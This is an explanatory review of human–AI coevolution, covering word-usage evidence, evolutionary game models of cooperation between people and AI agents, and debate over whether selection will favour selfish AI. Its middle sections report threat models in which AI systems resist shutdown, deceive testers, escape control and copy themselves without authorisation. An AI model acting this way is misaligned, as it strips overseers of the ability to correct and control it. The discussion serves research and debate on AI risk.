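# Human–AI coevolution: theory and evidence on how people and AI systems shape each other

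## What human–AI coevolution means and how it is modelled

Human–AI coevolution is the process in which people change their behaviour in response to AI systems while developers and users change, keep or discard those systems in response to people. Evolutionary biologists, game theorists, economists and computer scientists all study it, but they have rather different ideas of what "coevolution" implies. Their shared question is which AI designs will become common, and under what conditions. A design here means the policy or disposition that carries over from one version or copy of a system to the next.

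The recent history of the verb "delve" shows the process on a small scale. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" occurred 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026.

Language models probably picked up their overuse of "delve" from people. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, cites work by Juzek and Ward suggesting that the overuse most likely came from tuning the models on human judgments of which answers are better, rather than from the text they first learned from. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that people abruptly began saying "delve" and other words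 ChatGPT uses often more frequently after its release. The research attributes the rise to ChatGPT, based on a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without it.

Researchers disagree about why the word then declined. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, examined the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints and found that the decline began in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly pointed out such words. They attribute it to authors who kept using the models but avoided the telltale words, since a change of model would have taken longer to show. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing the word. They point out that only some of the well-known markers declined, while "underscore" kept rising, from 0.83 in 2024 to 1.23 in 2026. Lee's Korean data give some support to this explanation, because the favoured words change between 2025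 and 2026 in step with model generations. Both explanations could be right if self-editing caused the first drop and new models caused the near-disappearance two years later. Developers do sometimes respond to complaints about style. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to follow requests to avoid em dashes, which it used to ignore.

### Strict and loose senses of the word

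Whether the story of "delve" counts as coevolution depends on the definition. Biologists usually cite a 1980 essay by the ecologist Daniel Janzen, who proposed using the word when a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in another, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. Yoder (2025), in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, traces how biologists later narrowed this definition to specific, simultaneous, reciprocal adaptation by two species, although Janzen did not require the changes to be simultaneous.

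Coevolution in the strict sense means that each population changes what succeeds in the other. The relationship between oxpeckers, African birds that pick ticks off large hoofed mammals, and those mammals does not seem to meet this definition. The birds adapted to the mammals and both benefit, but according to *Host–Parasite Coevolution in Primates*, it is doubtful that the mammals ever evolved in response.

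In the loose sense, coevolution means any lasting mutual influence. Astronomers, for example, use the word for black holes and star formation. Pedreschi and colleagues use this sense when they define human–AI coevolution as continuous influence between people and algorithms. Geng and Trotta also use the term loosely.

Yoder makes a good argument for tolerating looser uses of "coevolution". Biologists have seldom documented strict coevolution in wild populations, because they have to measure selection on two species and show that the interaction caused it. Milkweeds and the monarch butterflies that feed on them are a standard example, but researchers did not measure selection on the butterflies' ability to handle the plant's poisons until 2021, sixteen years after they had measured selection on the poisons. If the strict sense excludes most of the textbook cases, Yoder suggests, biologists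 would do better to ask how species shape each other than whether they meet the definition. However, Futuyma and Slatkin worried in 1983 that "coevolution" used too broadly means no more than "evolution".

The strict sense matters more for the question of which AI designs spread, because mutual influence can go on for years without making any design more common than its rivals. A chatbot's users may pick up its vocabulary, and its developer may retrain it on what they write, but the chatbot may still gain or lose users because of its price. The "delve" case would count as strict coevolution only if people kept or copied some models over others partly because of the models' writing style, which word counts cannot show.

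### How people and AI systems change

Natural selection requires three conditions, in the summary that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave and that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited:

- Variation: individuals in the population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
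- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in what they contribute to later generations.

The listed conditions require neither genes nor an intention to reproduce. Habits that people copy from one another can meet them, and AI designs might too, though biologists and AI researchers argue about how fully.

People respond to AI systems mostly by learning, either from the results of their own choices or by imitating others who seem to do well. They also respond through institutions such as transparency laws, which change what people expect of an AI system and therefore how they treat it. Most models hold the number of people constant, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lets the human population grow or shrink depending on what AI systems do.

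AI systems change when developers redesign them or train them on new data, which people produce, often under the influence of earlier systems. These changes alter what a system does, so they supply variation. Users also choose among systems, and companies decide how many copies to run and for how long. These decisions alter how many copies of a design exist, and this is where selection acts most plainly. Training on human feedback falls between the two, since human raters reward some outputs over others within a single system. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) counts both this training and users' preference for one model over another as processes in which people select among AI algorithms.

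### The games

Most of the mathematical work uses a few games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get R if both cooperate and P if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

The donation game is a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma with only two numbers. A cooperator gives up c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does neither. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

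The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In the version that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe, each of n players puts an amount between 0 and 1 into a common pool. A factor r multiplies the pool, and all n players share the result equally, whatever they put in. Player i therefore receives

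(r/n) × (sum of all contributions) − (player i's own contribution).

With four players and r = 2, a player gets back only half of each unit they contribute. If all four contribute 1, each gains 1. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute 1, that player gains 1.5 and the other three gain 0.5 each. Both games are social dilemmas because each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

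Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced, does not require players to reason about their strategies. It treats payoff as fitness, meaning the rate at which others copy a strategy. This assumes that people imitate strategies with higher payoffs. Applying it to AI systems needs more care, because payoff must then represent whatever leads people to run more copies of a design, such as revenue or popularity. A design that scores well in a donation game does not necessarily score well on those measures.

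### Rules for copying

The replicator equation describes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A strategy's share x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population).

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gives up 1 to give the other player 3. If 60 per cent of the population cooperate, each player meets a cooperator 60 per cent of the time, so a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 and a defector's is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The population average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.2, and the share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.6 × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.24 per unit of time. After a tenth of a unit, the share is roughly 57.6 per cent. It keeps falling towards zero, and the average payoff falls with it from 1.2 towards 0. Selection here makes everyone worse off, and much of the theory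 therefore looks for mechanisms, such as reputation or repeated meetings, that change the result.

Real populations are finite, and people copy with some randomness. The Fermi rule is a common way of putting both into a model. One individual, A, compares payoffs with another, B, both picked at random, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(payoff of B − payoff of A))).

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the payoffs make no difference and A copies B half the time. If B earns 1 more than A, the probability of copying is about 73 per cent at β = 1 and above 99.9 per cent at β = 10. A can also copy B when B earns less, but this becomes rare as β grows.

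In a finite population, a strategy can spread to everyone by chance alone, so modellers calculate its fixation probability, which is the probability that it spreads from a single individual to the whole population. Suppose one cooperator appears among nine defectors, again with b = 3 and c = 1. At β = 0, the cooperator's strategy takes over one time in ten, as any strategy starting with one individual would in a population of ten. Under the Fermi rule, the probability drops to about 5 per cent at β = 0.1 and about one in 220,000 at β = 1. A single defector among nine cooperators takes over about 17 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 74 per cent at β = 1. When new strategies appear rarely, the population nearly always has a single strategy, and the fixation probabilities determine how long it spends with each one. Results can therefore depend heavily on β, which modellers usually assume rather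 than measure.

This approach has a known weakness in how it models people. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices, leaving up to 38 per cent unexplained. They also cite evidence that people often copy what others do without regard to what others earn, which they may not be able to see. They prefer reinforcement learning, in which each player keeps a running score for each action and revises it by trial and error. This can produce different results about when cooperation survives.

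### One-sided and two-sided models

In a one-sided model, either people or the AI can adapt, but the other's behaviour is fixed. In a two-sided model, both change in response to each other. Han and colleagues describe a large body of one-sided work that places hard-coded artificial agents among people who adapt. They defend it as a source of intuition but grant that it is far simpler than current systems.

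The difference can reverse a prediction. In an example that keeps b = 3 and c = 1, people play the donation game only against AI agents. Some agents are Samaritans, which cooperate with everyone. The rest, a share y, are discriminatory and cooperate only with people who cooperate. A person who cooperates gets 3 from every agent and loses 1, for a payoff of 2. A person who defects gets 3 from Samaritans only, for an average payoff of 3 × (1 − y). Cooperation has the higher payoff only if y is above one third, so human cooperation dies out in a one-sided model with y fixed at 0.2.

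When AI designs also spread by payoff, the discriminatory design gains ground as long as anyone defects, because a discriminatory agent's payoff is 1 higher than a Samaritan's when it meets a defector and the same otherwise. If half the people cooperate at the start and both sides follow the replicator equation at the same speed, human cooperation falls to about 43 per cent while y rises from 0.2 to one third. Cooperation then rises towards 100 per cent, and the discriminatory design's advantage shrinks towards zero as defectors disappear.

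This is coevolution in the strict sense, because the mix of AI designs determines which human behaviour succeeds and human behaviour determines which design succeeds. A model cannot show this if it holds either side fixed, or if both sides change but neither affects the other's payoffs.

The optimistic result also assumes that the agents' own payoffs in the game determine how many copies people make of them. If paying customers determine this instead, those who defect will prefer Samaritans, and selection could run in the opposite direction. Much of the disagreement about which AI designs will spread is about who or what determines how often each design is copied.

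Biologists can make a similar comparison in the laboratory. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, bacteria and a virus that infects them evolved together in some treatments, and only one of them could evolve in others. The virus did not change significantly when it evolved alone. Bacteria that evolved alone grew faster than before, but not as fast as infected bacteria that had evolved with the virus. Even this experiment only suggests coevolution, because it did not directly test for reciprocal selection.

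### From Butler to the 2026 research agenda

The idea that machines evolve through their dealings with people is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, writing as "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection has done for plants and animals. Clocks might go extinct, for example, if everyone came to prefer watches. He thought machines would one day rule over people but treat them kindly, because machines would need people to feed, repair and, above all, reproduce them. He allowed that machines might eventually develop their own reproductive organs, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

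In November 2026, Lo and Zhao discussed a gap in Butler's argument. Machines as a group may depend on people even if no one kind of machine gains an advantage by treating people well. If a helpful design produces benefits that also reach its unhelpful rivals, it alone bears the burden of producing those benefits.

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, discussed a real example, the computer virus. Viruses copied themselves from disk to disk and had clear lineages, but random changes to their code almost always broke them, so they evolved mainly through human programmers who wrote new versions. Farmer and Belin regarded this dependence as a symbiosis. They thought viruses could still be called partly alive, since many natural organisms cannot live without others. They expected economic incentives to lead to artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years, and thought these would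 evolve very fast because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. They called this a Lamarckian element, after the older theory that parents pass on what they acquire in life. Their example also counts against Butler's premise, because computer viruses depend on people without being useful to the people whose machines they occupy.

Han and colleagues turned these themes into a research programme in 2026. Its six parts cover cooperation in hybrid populations of people and AI agents, culture that machines produce or pass on, language, delegation, differences in how people and AI systems reach judgments, and regulation. They acknowledge that existing models leave out the wide differences between real agents and the way the law changes while people adapt. Most models also treat every agent as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together.

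### What each kind of evidence can establish

A verbal argument such as Butler's can describe a mechanism and what would follow from it, but it cannot establish how strong the mechanism is or which of two opposing mechanisms has the larger effect. It can also omit a necessary step without anyone noticing.

Mathematical models and simulations make a skipped step in an argument easier to notice. The author of a model has to state its assumptions and can check whether the conclusion follows from them. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who argued in 1963 that a simulation will not run if its author has forgotten a necessary mechanism. That is perhaps too generous, since many programs run with something important missing. Models can also be used to compare scenarios, but a model cannot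 by itself establish whether its assumptions hold for actual people and AI companies.

Experiments can establish cause and effect because the experimenter decides who meets which AI agent. But they are usually short, and Han and colleagues list as an open question how to connect short-term behaviour in the laboratory with long-term evolution in a hybrid population. Like a model, an experiment can also be one-sided, as it is when only the people in it can change.

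Observing deployed systems is the only way to learn what has happened, but observational evidence is the hardest kind to interpret. Holme and Tsvetkova note that in systems with feedback loops, where two things keep influencing each other, the usual language of cause and effect breaks down. Confounding also makes it hard to attribute a change to AI. Kosch and colleagues found that the words in CHI papers grew markedly longer in the 2020s, but they date the break in the trend for long words to 2021, in papers submitted more than two years before ChatGPT was public. The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit that year. They conclude that language models sped up a change already under way, and they grant that their data cannot separate the effect of the new format from any effect of the tools at the break itself.

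## Arguments from evolutionary biology about which AI systems will spread

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines would need them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, instead argues from evolutionary theory that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they have no motivation to cooperate with people. Biologists and philosophers have since debated whether this follows. They mainly disagree about who will control the copying of AI systems, and how well.

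### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks relies on two premises. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In more detail, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ in their goals and in the limits on what they will do.
2. Companies keep and copy the systems that perform well and drop the others.
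3. Copies and successors resemble the systems they came from.
4. When companies compete, agents with weaker limits tend to perform better, so companies copy those agents more.
5. Competition also pushes companies to hand more decisions to AI and to check fewer of them.
6. AI systems eventually build their own successors, and the designs that are best at spreading become common whatever people want.

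Steps 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They are hard to dispute, but they also hold for cars and breakfast cereals, so they don't establish much by themselves.

For step 4, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so it should usually earn more for its owner. This assumes that it correctly judges the risk of getting caught, and that fines and lost customers don't cancel the gain.

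Steps 4 and 5 require competition among developers. Hendrycks illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory, OpenMind, which discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else develops their own. With no rivals, OpenMind's researchers can decide what AI is like. Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable. In a competitive market, one careful developer would not help much, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete its own.

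However, competition alone produces only a limited kind of selfishness. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught does so for the company that owns it, and companies would have little reason to buy an agent that put its own survival ahead of their profits. The conclusion that AI systems will pursue their own interests therefore depends on step 6, where AI escapes human choice. Hendrycks suggests that agents might persuade their overseers to delegate more, or become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that nobody dares switch them off. Once AI systems build their successors, a generation could take minutes, and selection could change the population very quickly.

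Hendrycks also expects many agents to preserve themselves because an agent cannot achieve its goals if it stops functioning. This is a separate argument, usually called instrumental convergence. It would apply to a single AI system that had never competed with anything, so it does not support the claim that selection produces selfishness.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, so a system succeeds by spreading.

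Developers already use breeder methods. One of the paper's examples, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, is AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The three researchers think systems like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. But people still choose the tests, which largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions.

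Their main example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than thirty years ago. Small programs with no assigned goal copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce. Hosts became immune to some of them, and hyper-parasites followed.

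Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence or any intention to cheat. But Ray designed it without a breeder, so it gives no evidence about how likely the ecosystem scenario is for commercial AI.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry about the breeder scenario, because AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because people are cleverer. Farmers have bred plants for larger fruit and cows for more milk, but these traits don't help a plant or cow escape human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the three researchers expect selection for cognitive ability to make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control. Developers could therefore get the abilities they selected for and still lose control of the systems.

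One argument from evolutionary biology is that AI could become dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence at all. On this view, the more important milestone is when AI systems can keep evolving greater complexity.

Imperfect control of evolving AI could make things worse by favouring the systems that evade it, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. On this argument, human control over AI reproduction has to be complete. But the comparison applies only if some systems survive and pass on what helped them survive. A company that deletes the only copy of a misbehaving model, and builds nothing from it, does not make later models more resistant to control.

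### The domestication analogy

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning covers anything that satisfies Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. In the narrow meaning, selection is blind, with nobody choosing what reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks uses the broad meaning to establish that selection applies to AI, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the narrow one.

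Critics of the view that natural selection will make AI systems selfish point to dogs. Dogs met the three conditions for natural selection, since they varied, inherited their temperaments and reproduced at different rates. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least stopped them from breeding. If AI companies, customers and regulators get rid of systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, selection could make AI systems less selfish too.

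Boudry and Friederich call an organism domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while fully controlling their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also accept a conditional form of Hendrycks's conclusion: if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, selection could produce selfish systems that gravely endanger people.

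*Evolvable AI* replies that this view assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose learned parameters the developer has published. Even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or for evading filters, and an attacker may select for offensive capability. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes bred medieval crops and dogs, and Boudry argues that this variety of breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. Boudry adds that a harmful AI system would still serve a human purpose, as cigarettes do.

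This answer successfully defends the claim that selection isn't blind, but it makes the claim much less reassuring. Which designs spread depends on what people reward, and people often reward things they would not choose on reflection. Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring some animals without intending any lasting change. People who keep returning to the most flattering chatbot may likewise be selecting for flattery without intending to.

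Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence makes systems harder to control. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster without being harder to control. The example shows that ability in one domain can grow without a desire to dominate. But Boudry and Friederich point out that chess programs lack situational awareness, meaning a conception of what they are and how people trained them. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems that have it. Chess is therefore weak evidence about the systems that worry Hendrycks.

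Developers, like breeders, can't select against a trait they never observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

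Boudry and Friederich have a partial answer for deliberate deception. An AI system that hides its selfishness to survive selection is already selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich grant that deceptive AI could arise in other ways, which they don't count as Darwinian. Their argument about the origin of selfishness seems right, but it is less helpful if training produces some deception by accident and testing then removes only the deception that testers notice.

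The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. In April 2026, *Evolvable AI* still said that no known agent could fully replicate itself, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on.

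Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems because computer viruses have evolved mainly through human programmers, as Farmer and Belin noted in 1991, while feral AI systems that could rewrite themselves would not need programmers to evolve.

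A trait produced by domestication may not last once animals escape. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* reports that farmed mink had lost up to 29 per cent of their braincase volume relative to body size, and that feral mink had regained most of it. The parallel is loose, since the feral mink's bodies had shrunk while their braincases stayed about the same size.

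### Losing influence while keeping control of copying

People could also end up with AI systems that serve them badly even if no system goes feral. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for conflict, collusion and failed coordination between AI agents. These pressures come from both training and the choices of the people who deploy and use the agents. For example, developers who select agents for beating rivals may get agents more aggressive than anyone wanted. This claim is weaker than Hendrycks's and easier to defend, because it requires only that selection sometimes favours bad dispositions, not that selfish designs win overall.

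Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, focus more on selection among institutions. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. An institution that replaces people with AI has less reason to look after them. If it also becomes faster or cheaper to run, its rivals come under pressure to replace people too. Human influence could shrink in this way even if no AI system sought power.

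Managers and officials could go on approving every copy of every AI system while the institutions they work for depended less and less on the public. This is a problem for the domestication analogy, which assumes that breeders select for what people want. The problem is more serious if votes, laws and property rights stop protecting people once their labour is worth little. Kulveit and colleagues think these protections would weaken, because economic power influences politics and culture.

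### Whether people and AI could become one individual

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, two evolutionary biologists, asked in PNAS in 2025 whether people and AI might eventually stop being separate populations and go through a major evolutionary transition. In such a transition, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger individual, and selection acts on the whole. Their main example is the complex cell, which began when two ancient microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined together.

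*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, notes that AI systems already influence whom people meet as partners, what jobs they get and how they are educated, and that people increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions. The paper describes these as early signs of a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

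Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that humans and AI would form an individual only if the combination itself varied, reproduced and passed on its traits, so dependence alone is not enough. Current language models don't meet this condition. Rainey describes them as having "persistence without descent", although developers retrain and update them and they influence the conditions in which people live.

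Rainey describes how this could change if institutions gave every child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents used. Families and their AI systems would then form joint lineages. One difficulty is that human generations take decades, so a child's inherited AI system would need to keep its distinctive traits through many rounds of replacement for selection to have much effect.

Companies seem a more plausible case. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff and get a second company much like the first. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI system and staff that produced the most descendants, and Rainey expects these companies to select employees who comply with the AI system's routines.

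It is unclear whether people should welcome such a transition. Hochberg notes that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Rainey compares people to the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, has lost most of its genome and is controlled by the nucleus. The stability of the whole would be little comfort to people in that position, and having created AI would not guarantee them a better one.

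In September 2026 a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, took up the related idea of symbiogenesis, in which organisms combine to create new forms of life. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* lists the organisers as James Evans of the University of Chicago, Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google, which partly funded the meeting. Evans considers symbiogenesis a promising alternative to thinking of AI as either a tool or a master. The group plans a position paper, but so far it has mostly framed the question rather than answered it. Rainey's conditions about reproduction and inheritance would be a good test of any answer it gives.

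### What selection acts on

Companies, model families and prompts could all be units of selection, and the evolutionary arguments look different for each. The table compares four candidates.

| Possible unit | How copying works | Where variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Computers copy the file almost perfectly | Further training, or merging two models |
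| Model family | A developer builds a successor, reusing some data, code and methods | Redesign, including ideas from rivals |
| Prompt | People or programs reuse the text | Deliberate or random edits |
| Company | Rivals imitate it, or staff leave to found similar companies | Management decisions and new technology |

Weights have the most faithful inheritance, but selection cannot act on differences if every copy is identical. In plant and animal cells, copying errors supply new variation, though they generally change at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per cell generation. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks leaves unclear whether new variation in AI would come from copying errors or from designers. At present it must come almost entirely from designers and training, since accidental changes to a file are rare and seldom useful.

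Inheritance is much looser in a model family than in organisms. A developer can train a trait out between one version and the next, or borrow a method from a competitor. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes the lineages and makes natural selection a less useful explanation. Rainey goes further and treats a retrained model as one thing that changes over time, not as a parent with offspring. But on this view selection can still act between families. If users leave one family for another, the second family's traits become more common even though neither family has reproduced biologically.

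The choice of unit can also change which traits succeed. A flattering prompt may spread from user to user while damaging the reputation of the model family it runs on. A family with a good reputation may lose the benefit if careless imitators share it, so Lo and Zhao use their growth model to examine how reliably human help reaches the lineage that earned it.

### Redesign, magnitudes and thresholds

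Directed redesign is probably the biggest difference between AI and organisms. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, make large changes in one step and correct their mistakes, whereas mutations occur without regard to what would be useful. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where variation comes from. They think it matters more whether intelligent people guide the selection. Redesign can therefore counteract selection for bad traits, but it doesn't rule out such selection.

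A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the two might combine. Suppose companies copy an unscrupulous design at a rate 10 per cent higher per generation than a careful one, because it earns more. Developers also turn a fraction of the unscrupulous systems into careful ones in each generation. If s is the copying advantage and m is the fraction corrected, the unscrupulous design can persist only if

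(1 + s) × (1 − m) > 1.

With s = 0.1, the unscrupulous design dies out if developers correct more than about 9 per cent of the systems that use it per generation. If they correct 5 per cent, it settles at 45 per cent of all systems. If they correct none, it takes over. People who accept Hendrycks's argument up to step 4 could therefore expect quite different outcomes, depending on their guesses about s and the correction rate. Redesign could also make matters worse, if developers found the unscrupulous design more profitable and converted the careful systems instead.

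Verbal arguments cannot provide either number, and they also leave the boundary between breeding and an ecosystem vague. Many real cases would fall in between, such as a published model that hobbyists modify and automated agents deploy. It is unclear how much human choice could disappear before selection began to favour selfishness.

Müller and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with the precautionary principle. They want governments to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, because some experts think society could collapse. This may be a good reason to regulate early, but it is not evidence that collapse is likely.

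Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think it will be hard to use in governance until it has measurable thresholds. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to existing risk management. The assessment would cover the whole system of agents around a model, because a model that cannot evolve by itself might be part of a system that can. Regulators would need a test like this to determine which systems a restriction on copying applied to.

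## Games in which people adapt and the AI's behaviour is fixed

Evolutionary game theory can quantify some of the pressures that these arguments describe. In most models of hybrid populations, only the people adapt, while a fixed number of AI agents follow a fixed rule. These models can show how each AI design changes which behaviour succeeds among people.

### Samaritan and Discriminatory AI

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared Samaritan AI, which cooperates with everyone, and Discriminatory AI, which cooperates only with cooperators, in a population of N people and M AI agents. In the main model, Discriminatory AI never misjudges anyone. The basic version is well-mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. It repeats three steps:

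1. Everyone plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, and a person's payoff is the average over all N + M − 1 partners.
2. One person, picked at random, looks at a role model picked at random from the people and the AI agents.
3. The person adopts the role model's behaviour with the probability given by the Fermi rule.

In this model, people can copy AI agents, but not the reverse. A defector who looks at a Samaritan agent sees cooperation and may copy it. A Discriminatory agent defects against defectors, so a defector who looks at one sees only defection and has nothing new to copy.

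The two designs also change payoffs differently, which is easiest to see in the donation game. Let k be the number of people who cooperate. A cooperator receives b from the other k − 1 cooperators and from all M agents, whichever design they have, and pays c in every meeting:

payoff of a cooperator = b(k − 1 + M)/(N + M − 1) − c.

A defector receives b from k people and pays nothing. Samaritan agents give the defector b as well, and Discriminatory agents don't. The payoff gap, meaning a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's, is therefore:

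- with Samaritan AI, −c − b/(N + M − 1);
- with Discriminatory AI, b(M − 1)/(N + M − 1) − c.

The first gap is always negative. Samaritan agents help cooperators and defectors equally, so adding more of them never gives cooperators the higher payoff. Human cooperation can increase only if people copy the agents despite the lower payoff.

The second gap turns positive once

M(b − c) > (N − 1)c + b.

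In a large population, this means Discriminatory agents must make up more than c/b of everyone. People then do better by cooperating, however few currently cooperate.

### A worked case

Booker and colleagues judge a design by comparing two fixation probabilities. Cooperation is favoured if a single cooperator among defecting people is more likely to take over than a single defector among cooperating people. For Discriminatory AI, the ratio of the two probabilities is

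e^(β × (N − 1) × payoff gap).

For Samaritan AI, the ratio has an additional factor, (N + M − 1)!/((N − 1)! M!), which represents the one-way copying from AI to people. (The preprint misprints one of the transition probabilities behind these ratios, with (N − k)/k where it needs (N − k)/N, the chance of picking a defector. The ratios themselves are consistent with the correct version.)

With 100 people, b = 4, c = 1 and M Discriminatory AI agents, cooperation has a higher payoff than defection if 3M > 103, so at least 35 agents are needed. The payoff for cooperation minus the payoff for defection is about −0.008 with 34 agents and about +0.015 with 35.

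Ten Discriminatory agents leave the gap at −0.67, so they don't favour cooperation at any positive β. Ten Samaritan agents leave it lower, at −1.04, but the copying factor is about 4.3 × 10¹³, so the ratio is 4.3 × 10¹³ × e^(−102.6β). This is above one only if β is below about 0.31.

The same formulas give the share of time that people spend cooperating in the long run, if new strategies appear rarely:

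| β | 10 Samaritan | 10 Discriminatory | 35 Samaritan | 35 Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 64% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 81% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

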